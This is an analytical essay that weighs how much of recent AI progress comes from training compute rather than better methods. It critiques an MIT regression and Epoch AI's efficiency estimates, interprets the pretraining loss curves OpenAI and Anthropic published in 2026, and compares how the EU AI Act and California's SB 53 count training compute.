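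But the efficiency ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic can't be known to within a factor of 1.2, so the study cannot rank the two companies. Mertens and colleagues normally required more than three models before estimating an effect for a company, but made an exception for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so each of these probably has three models or fewer. Models from the same developer differ widely in efficiency, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If that variation follows a bell curve, the ratio between two averages of three models each has a standard error of about a factor of 3. The compute figures for closed models are also estimates by outsiders, and a 25% error in one company's figures could reverse the order.

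### What the frontier result compares

The 80–90% figure comes from a separate calculation with just two models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last, GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute (10^27.6 FLOP, up from 10^23.9). At a slope of 0.789, that extra compute predicts a gain of 2.9, which is more than the actual gain.

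These models came out about a year and a half apart, so the result describes how the frontier moved over that time. It doesn't show that compute explains why one company's model is better than a rival's at the same date, because two companies with equal compute could have moved the frontier together.

The percentages describe each model's level of performance. Scale accounts for 77% of Llama 2's level and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers if the baseline is a tiny model of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a baseline of 10²² FLOP, the shares would be 52% and 81%. Nothing in the data makes one baseline correct, so the "80–90%" figure depends partly on which one is chosen.

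The figure for GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem. It is an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips, the company would have needed about nine months for such a run in 16-bit arithmetic, using every chip it had at the end of 2024. A commenter on Scher's LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but gives no calculation.

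The table shows the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 under three compute figures, with the regression's coefficients held fixed. The middle compute figure is Grok 4's. Columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of the gain, in log-odds | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (the study) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
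| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

With the lowest estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, compute still accounts for three quarters of the gain. But compute's share of GPT-4.5's level falls from 88% to 76%, about the same as Llama 2's, so the finding that the frontier became more compute-driven no longer holds. The study's estimate also implies that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient by OpenAI's standards, and most of that inefficiency disappears if the model used less compute.

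The choice of slope matters as much. With the slope of 0.467 for large models, compute accounts for 68% of the gain at the study's figure and 44% at the lowest figure. The 44% is probably too low, because overstated compute for closed models would also have flattened that slope. On a fair reading of the study, compute seems to account for somewhere between half and nine tenths of the frontier's rise.

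The data also allow a rough comparison of two contemporaries. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored 73.2%, which is 0.7 below GPT-4.5 in log-odds. If GPT-4.5 was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it used about 60 times V3's compute, and the full-sample slope predicts a gap of 1.4. The actual gap was half that, so compute "explains" 200% of it. DeepSeek's methods offset the excess, as if they had made up for a factor of 8 in compute. DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from a reasoning model, which helps explain this.

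### The robustness checks

Mertens and colleagues anticipated several of these objections and tested their results against them. They replaced the logistic curve with two asymmetric versions, replaced the three periods with quarters and then with a smooth trend over months, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. None of these changes made much difference. On a second benchmark, MATH Level 5, scale accounted for 75% of frontier performance at the start and 73% at the end, close to the main result, although individual models varied even more in efficiency.

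In their most relevant check, Mertens and colleagues drop every model whose compute figure came from LifeArchitect.ai, including GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and they report that scaling is still the main source of frontier growth, contributing 1.5 in log-odds.

That check appears to contain an error. It puts V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, the result of 6ND when N is total instead of active parameters. The correct figure is about 10^24.5 FLOP, an eighteenth as much. V3 therefore had about four times Llama 2's compute, which accounts for a gain of only 0.5 in log-odds. The study's table lists a total gain of 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the gain calculated from the two models' scores is 1.8. With the corrected compute, scale explains about a quarter of that gain.

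A quarter is probably too low for the frontier in general, because refitting the regression with the correct figure would change its slope slightly and DeepSeek is an unusually efficient developer. But the check doesn't support the main result in the way Mertens and colleagues say it does. The error would also help explain why DeepSeek ranks last among the developers.

### Epoch AI's estimate of progress in methods

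Ho and colleagues approach the same question from the other side, by estimating how fast methods improve. They use the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on an earlier scale where GPT-4o stands at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and assume that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate takes two steps. They first measure k within families of models that one developer trained with a single recipe, so that only compute differs. Three families had enough data (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each), and k averaged 0.168. They then calculate b for every model with a compute estimate, leaving out models known to be distilled. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

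exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates are very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the 95% intervals for the three families together span 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Ho and colleagues give methods a larger role than the MIT study does. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and they calculate that better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half as much, with no growth in compute. Their range for this contribution is 0.1 to 0.5, so methods could account for between a fifth and nine tenths of the progress.

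The two studies roughly agree on the pace of shared progress, despite their different headlines. The MIT factor of 7.5 covers about 20 months, from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. That is 3.4-fold a year, well inside Epoch AI's interval. In the MIT regression, all of that progress occurs by the middle period, when the effect is 0.702, compared with 0.692 in the last. The field's methods probably didn't stop improving in 2024, so the annual rate is only a rough guide.

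Other estimates of efficiency progress vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's early 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's personal best guess is 10-fold for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This disagreement matters beyond comparing developers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could become self-accelerating, more than all the other inputs combined.

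### Why compute and time are hard to separate

The estimates vary so much partly because developers increased compute and improved their methods during the same years. Suppose that every leading model took 4.5 times as much compute as the leading model a year earlier, and that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Any value of k then fits the frontier perfectly, because a smaller benefit from compute just leaves more for methods to explain:

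| Slope k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22-fold |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6-fold |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7-fold |

These figures are close to Ho and colleagues' actual results. The Llama 3.1 family has a slope of 0.12, which gives an estimate of 20-fold. Fitting one slope to all models, regardless of recipe, raises it to 0.22 and lowers the estimate to 2.7-fold. Ho and colleagues consider that slope biased upwards because models with more compute also tend to have better methods. An ordinary regression on compute and release date together also gives 20-fold.

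The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* relates training compute to the length of task a model can complete. Readers noticed that release date predicted task length better than compute did. One commenter attributed this partly to the sample, which contained only frontier models. To separate the effects of compute and release date, an analyst needs models of very different sizes from the same date.

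The main advantage of the MIT sample is that it includes such models. But besides using less compute, the small models of a given year may have different training text, more overtraining or a stronger teacher model than the large ones, and each of these differences would bias the slope.

Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that estimates can also be biased because developers choose how much to scale after seeing how good their methods are. Companies with the best methods may also train on the most data, in which case a regression would attribute some of the benefit of those methods to scale. Alternatively, a company with better methods may see no need to scale up because it is already ahead, as in Whitfill's hypothetical example of Anthropic beating xAI with modest amounts of data. A regression would then underestimate the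 effect of scale and overestimate progress in methods.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% when better methods tended to come with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to come with less (a correlation of −0.5). These estimates depend on how much methods differ between companies, which Whitfill had to assume.

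There is some evidence for the second case. In experiments with fixed methods, the exponent that relates loss to data is about 0.37. In a 2024 study by Ho and other researchers, which used data from published models, it was only about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, Whitfill tentatively concludes that the study overstated the rate about ninefold. Taken literally, that would reduce its estimated yearly gain from threefold to about 13%. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data. Ho has called the criticism potentially devastating.

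The MIT regression is less exposed to this problem because it includes developer effects. These control for any permanent difference between companies, but not for a company's improvement over time or its decision to save its best methods for its largest run. If OpenAI saves its best methods this way, the regression's estimate of the effect of scale includes some of the effect of those methods.

### When methods work better at larger scale

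The gain from a better method can depend on the amount of compute, although this section has so far treated it as a fixed multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained older and newer network designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the factor would exceed 20,000.

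Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the ratio of parameters to text. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the same MIT group, most of the other innovations gave small gains that didn't depend on scale and together came to less than a factor of 10. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test data quality or post-training, which Epoch AI's essay describes as important.

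If methods work better at larger scale, it is unclear how to divide credit between methods and compute. A developer that adopts the Transformer and then scales up gets a benefit that neither step would have produced alone. Two companies with identical methods but different compute would also appear to have different methods, because the one with more compute benefits more from them.

Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the slope change between periods. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was smaller than its standard error, and they concluded there was no evidence of a change. However, the test isn't precise enough to rule out an increase of that size, which would widen the gap between a model of 10²² FLOP and one of 10²⁶ by 0.64 in log-odds, nearly as much as all the shared progress in the study.

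### The debate on catching up

Scher's post measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute. This affects how long a lead based on compute can last. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's index scores for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score thresholds, Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute that any model had used to reach it, and fitted a line to the decline.

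The training compute needed to reach the median capability threshold fell by a factor of 16 each year. Giving more weight to thresholds with better data produced an average factor of almost 60. Taking other research into account, Scher estimates a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

One critic in the comments argued that the method was unreliable because the rates for single thresholds ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The critic also claimed that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The critic argued that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so catching up with them would be easy and would be little evidence about catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got rates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result.

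Other objections still applied. Later models may be more heavily tuned for benchmarks, reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute to answer, and closed models such as o1 are missing because no one outside their developers has good compute figures for them. By the end, the two sides were close, and both thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that somebody would match it by September 2026 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the critic predicted 3 × 10²³.

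Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they can distil the leader's model, copy published methods, and start out knowing that the goal is achievable. Differences between developers can also look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Ho and colleagues point out that a naive calculation from this pair would give a 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, improvement in training efficiency a year. Much of the gap in compute between the two models must therefore come from differences between their developers.

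### What a regression on reasoning models would need

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Training compute alone would have understated the compute behind the models' scores. When they added the ten models as a check, the shares of variation stayed the same and frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

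The MIT study's exclusion of reasoning models matters most at the frontier. From September 2024, reasoning models raised the best score on Epoch AI's index more than twice as fast as other models did. The study therefore covers only the slower-improving models for the last six months of its period.

The closest substitutes for a statistical study are informal comparisons. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares o1-preview, o1 and o3 on competitive programming and the AIME mathematics competition. On a scale of human ability, each model was about one standard deviation better than the one before. Redwood Research guesses that the step from o1-preview to o1 took about ten times the compute, like the step from o1 to o3. This suggests a gain of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute, but all three models come from one company, so the comparison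 doesn't measure differences between developers.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 allow a rough estimate of a developer effect. With Epoch AI's average slope of 0.168, Grok 4's fivefold advantage in compute should have put it 0.27 units ahead of GPT-5, but it was 0.14 units behind. The difference of 0.41 units is equivalent to OpenAI having about 11 times as much compute, or 10 to 16 times with the slopes of the individual Llama families. But those slopes come from models without reasoning training, both compute figures are third-party estimates, and the two models may have reasoned for different lengths of time. The factor of 11 therefore includes any error from these sources as well as the effect of OpenAI's methods.

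A proper regression would have to separate at least three kinds of compute:

capability = a + k₁ × ln(pretraining compute) + k₂ × ln(RL compute) + k₃ × ln(compute per answer) + period effect + developer effect

To estimate how much of the gap compute explains, a study would need separate figures for pretraining and RL compute, because a single total would hide most changes in a small RL stage. It would have to test each model at several thinking budgets so that compute per answer varies within the model. It would also need to identify which releases share a base model, since three versions of one pretrained model don't provide three independent observations of pretraining. Developer effects would have to change over time, because OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have scaled up RL in different years. Finally, each developer would have to disclose several models of different sizes from the same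 period, including weak ones, or the study would again be unable to separate the effect of compute from that of date.

Even with fixed developer effects, this equation has 15 coefficients for ten developers and three periods. Estimating them with any precision would take data on several dozen models, but Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of RL compute covered three models.

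## What published pretraining loss curves show

A benchmark score combines the effects of pretraining, RL and thinking budget, which is one reason a regression on reasoning models would need so much data. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the losses of their base models over several years, which measure pretraining alone. Neither company gave the training compute used to reach each loss.

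### The two records

On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss curve, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and thought this goal justified showing competitors where OpenAI stands. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve, which begins with Claude 1.

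A model's loss depends on the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 90%, it would be 0.11. The published loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text.

The test text has to be new to the model, since a model can memorise text it has trained on. OpenAI staff quoted in the notes page *GPT 4.5* say they test on the company's internal code because they know it isn't public, and call it their best test.

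The table combines the losses in 机器之心's account with two rounded ones, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5, about 0.99 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, about 0.91 | Claude 1, 0.313 |
| February 2024 | | Claude 3 Opus, 0.295 |
| May–June 2024 | GPT-4o, 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.279 |
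| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.279 |
| April 2025 | o3, 0.902 | |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview, 0.250 |
| June 2026 | | Claude Fable 5, 0.250 |
| August 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.1, 0.248; internal model, 0.238 |
| September 2026 | | Claude Opus 5.5, 0.243; internal model, 0.231 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.761; internal model, 0.732 | Claude Fable 5.2, 0.237; internal model, 0.225 |

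Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, although 机器之心 in one place gives September.

### What can and can't be compared

The developers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 measure loss on different test data and in different units, so Astra's loss being more than three times Fable's doesn't mean that Astra is the worse predictor. Faisal reports that Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the curves.

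The tokenizer alone can change the reported loss substantially. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, the first company reports a loss of 0.80 and the second reports 0.64. The text also matters, because repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel. If both companies' figures were ordinary losses per token, GPT-6.2 Astra would typically give the right token a probability of 47% and Fable 5.2 would give it 79%. The two models have such similar benchmark scores that most of this difference must come from the text and the units.

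The same problem can arise within one company's curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer before GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fitted 5% more code into each token, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens, and the curve would hide a sizable improvement between the two models.

Some training choices also change the loss without making the finished model better or worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and whether the test text has the same format as the training text.

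We can compare the dates at which the curves bend and, more loosely, the percentage changes in loss. Changing units multiplies every loss on a curve by the same number, so the percentages stay the same. From March 2023 to February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by 11%, while OpenAI's fell by only 4%, even counting GPT-4.5, its best model of the period. From February 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic's fell by 15% and OpenAI's by 13%. However, some of the loss on any text is unavoidable, and that share probably differs between the two test sets, so a 15% fall on one isn't necessarily more progress than a 13% fall on the other.

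### The break in OpenAI's curve

Cotra and Denain fitted OpenAI's losses with two straight lines that meet at a break point. In the best fit, the break is in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

The ratio is quite uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio changes greatly if the earlier trend starts at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. A line from GPT-3.5, dated to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, to o3 falls by 0.036 a year, which would make the ratio about 4. A line from GPT-4 to o3 falls by only 0.004 a year, which would make it about 40. METR's fit uses all the released models, so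 no single model has that much influence, but there are few data points from the early years.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Since every model was evaluated on the same sample, an unusually easy or hard one would shift all the losses together, which wouldn't by itself bend the curve. But a small sample could happen to suit the newer models' training data.

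In an update to its analysis, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's (Techkoll). This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

For Anthropic's released models, the acceleration is small. Their loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.022 a year between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If the line ends at the November internal model instead of Fable 5.2, the recent rate is 0.043 a year, more than twice the early one. But released models appear on the curve at their release date, which may be months after training, while internal models appear before any release. Adding internal models to the end of a curve of released ones therefore makes the curve steeper.

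### Why ordinary scaling wouldn't produce a break

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, not a speed-up. The reason is visible in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. For a developer who always picks the best model size, it reduces to:

L = E + K / C^γ

C is effective pretraining compute, E is the unavoidable loss, and K is a constant. With the corrected constants for web text, γ is about 0.18.

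More compute can reduce only the avoidable part of the loss, L − E. If effective compute grows 4.5-fold every year, that part shrinks by about 24% a year. An avoidable loss of 0.20 would fall by 0.047 in the first year and 0.036 in the second, so the loss curve gradually flattens even though compute grows at a steady rate.

How much faster would effective compute have to grow to make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast? The formula gives the speed of the fall:

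yearly fall in loss ≈ γ × (L − E) × ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Just before and just after the break, γ and L − E are the same. The logarithm of the growth factor must therefore rise 7.1-fold, which means raising the growth factor itself to the power of 7.1. We don't need to know E or γ for this. The table shows the yearly growth needed after the break, for METR's central ratio and both ends of its range:

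| Yearly growth before the break | Loss falls 4 times as fast | 7.1 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.6-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 5.1-fold | 18-fold | 58-fold |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 140-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 4.5-fold | 410-fold | 43,000-fold | 3.4 million-fold |

If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at a normal pace before 2026, it would have had to grow implausibly fast afterwards. So either OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled before 2026, or the loss on its code overstates how much pretraining has improved since.

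### What could have caused the break

gw favours the stall, and treats it as common knowledge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. From OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra followed Spud by five or six months. Outsiders usually put the largest runs at three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for at least one bigger run, using chips that had piled up during the stall. gw calls it a mistake for METR to have left this explanation out.

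The losses show a stall. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in April 2026, is at about the same level as GPT-4.5 from February 2025. The power of OpenAI's data centres grew more than ninefold in 2024 and 2025, so the company wasn't short of chips.

How much of the fall in OpenAI's loss comes from catching up with its old trend depends on whether the big improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 counts as normal progress. If it does, the trend line runs from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 and predicts a loss of 0.787 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is about half a year ahead of that line, so catching up would explain most of the fall. If it doesn't, the line runs from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 and predicts 0.845, so catching up would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

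gw's account also includes better pretraining methods, because Spud brought together two years of research. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, as saying that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency rather than more compute. Anthropic's record is consistent with this. Its loss has fallen by 15% since February 2025, although most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But Anthropic hasn't said which models those are, or how much compute went into Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from methods alone.

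A third possibility is that AI systems sped up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that additional research labour, much of it from AI, has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling the pace of all progress would double the slope of the loss curve, and something else would have to steepen it another 3.5 times to reach METR's central ratio. AI assistance should also have bent Anthropic's curve, since METR found the evidence of it there, but Anthropic's bend is the weaker one. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably come in 2027, which suggests that it hadn't happened by November 2026. AI help may well have contributed to the break, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause.

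The last explanation is that OpenAI's training data has become more like its test. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as an unglamorous detail that still brings gains. OpenAI tests on code, so a larger share of code would lower this loss more than it would improve the model in general. Newer training text could also give a model an advantage if the test code uses recent programming libraries. If Nesov is right in guessing that OpenAI kept extending the same base model through GPT-5.1, that advantage would arrive suddenly, with the first new base. Later models could also have an advantage if OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, because the later models may have learned from similar output.

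There is no public evidence for or against these effects, but they can't be the full explanation. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, and familiarity with OpenAI's code alone wouldn't have made that possible.

A stall followed by a release of accumulated compute and methods looks like the best explanation for most of the break. Public evidence supports it, and it's the only one of the four explanations under which the required growth in effective compute looks ordinary. The test data could still have made the break look larger than it was.

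More data would help settle this. When OpenAI published its record, Cotra hoped other companies would follow, and Anthropic did within two weeks. Google has published nothing comparable. A second test on very different text would be especially useful for telling the explanations apart. If OpenAI's loss curve on old novels also bent in February 2026, a larger share of code in training could hardly be the reason. A list of which releases share a base model would show how many separate pretraining runs the 13 points represent.

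### Why capability indices show no equal break

If a lower loss makes a model more capable, the 2026 break should also appear in capability scores. Techkoll reports that METR found no corresponding break in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI rose by 10.6 points in the year to December 2025 and by another 12.7 points by September 2026, about 1.6 times the earlier rate. That speedup is far short of sevenfold, and changes to the index could account for some of it.

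In a research note on December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR hypothesized that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures only the first ability, and writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower it. Scores on both indices also depend on the second ability, because models can use output tokens flexibly. This would explain how scores can rise while the loss barely changes, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

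On this view, OpenAI improved its models' use of tokens during 2024 and 2025, and then improved their pretraining in 2026. This timing fits nostalgebraist's finding that OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024, when its loss was nearly flat.

For the index to keep rising at a steady rate, though, gains from using more tokens must have slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That would be quite a coincidence, but there is some reason to expect the slowdown, since RL compute couldn't keep growing tenfold every few months.

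According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without a chain of thought. This offers some support for the hypothesis, which predicts this result when models are tested without the extra tokens.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives weaker evidence, from the earlier acceleration. It found faster progress on three of its four measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. METR's hypothesis would explain the exception if these limits left models less room to benefit from long work. Another possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that recent RL hadn't focused on tasks of this kind.

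The indices may also miss some progress, since a new mathematical result can't raise a model's score on a benchmark of problems with known answers. To test METR's hypothesis more directly, someone could give OpenAI's older and newer models the same tasks with the same small token budget. If the hypothesis is right, the trend in those scores should change slope in early 2026.

### From a loss to a compute figure

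Could an outsider work out from these curves how much more compute GPT-6.2 Astra took than GPT-4.5? The scaling formula gives the ratio of their effective compute:

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

The two losses, 0.876 and 0.761, are public. For γ we can borrow the 0.18 from web text, though the right value for OpenAI's models and code may be different. That leaves E, the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code. It must be below 0.732, because OpenAI's internal model has already reached that level, but otherwise an outsider can only guess:

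| Assumed unavoidable loss (E) | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2-fold |
| 0.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 0.6 | 21-fold |
| 0.7 | 380-fold |

The exponent matters too. With E at zero and the 2020 exponent of 0.050, the increase is 17-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

Estimating E, the minimum loss, from OpenAI's version numbers gives about 0.85, but GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is well below that, which would be impossible if 0.85 were the minimum. The estimate relies on a convention mentioned by staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, that each whole number stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a number should stand for about tenfold. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would then be separated by equal steps, and L − E should shrink by the same percentage in each step, which happens only if E is about 0.85. The discrepancy may have arisen because the convention was loose, GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model, or the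 change of tokenizer distorted the losses.

OpenAI could do the conversion properly by training several smaller models with one recipe and known compute, testing them on the same code, and fitting E, K and γ to the results. It would also have to allow for overtraining.

Even then, the result would be effective compute. For example, a 21-fold increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra could come from more compute alone, better methods alone, or any mix of the two, and the curve would look the same.

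This is why Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra had used equal compute, the whole improvement would have come from methods and data. If their compute differed, OpenAI would also need to know what the old recipe achieves at the new scale. Davidson raises the possibility that some methods work only at large scale, in which case their effect can't be cleanly separated from that of compute.

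## What compute disclosures would reveal

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, reportedly including RL. This is the most informative statement by a closed developer about the compute behind current models, but it gives only an upper limit, and Anthropic hasn't named the models it covers.

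### What Anthropic's statement settles

The statement shows that a developer can reach the frontier without a record-breaking training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that estimate is right, at least one Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth as much compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research. The disclosure doesn't establish this forecast.

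It is unclear whether the Mythos and Fable models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 were the Claude models that clearly took the overall lead on Epoch AI's public index in 2026. If McCandlish meant the overall lead, at least one of those two probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But an Opus model that set a programming record also advanced the frontier in a sense, and if McCandlish meant that kind of advance, every Fable model could have taken more.

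We also don't know how far below the threshold the other models are. Models trained with 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would both fit the statement, and that ninefold difference is larger than most of the differences researchers would like to explain. Anthropic also hasn't said whether it counts the compute used to train teacher models or generate synthetic text.

Testing Kaplan's broader claim, that better methods have dominated the growth in capability, requires compute figures for older models as well. Suppose a 2026 Claude model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3 × 10²⁵, compute only tripled between the two, and better methods must account for most of the gain in capability. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3 × 10²⁴, compute grew 30-fold and could account for much more of the gain. Anthropic has not published the training compute for either model.

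The statement also covers only Anthropic, not OpenAI. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges having no access to their figures. GPT-6.2 Astra could have taken five times as much compute as Fable 5.2, or less compute than Fable 5.2.

### What the law makes developers count

Some governments already require developers to keep track of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

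The laws also differ in what they count. Recital 111 of the EU Act, which explains how to read the threshold, describes a cumulative total that includes pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes, but doesn't mention synthetic data. A model might use 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 10²⁵ for RL and another 10²⁵ for generating synthetic data. Its total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the EU's rule but 9.5 × 10²⁵ under California's, which is below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

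DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, just short of the EU threshold. An RL stage with half the compute of R1's would push the model's total over that threshold.

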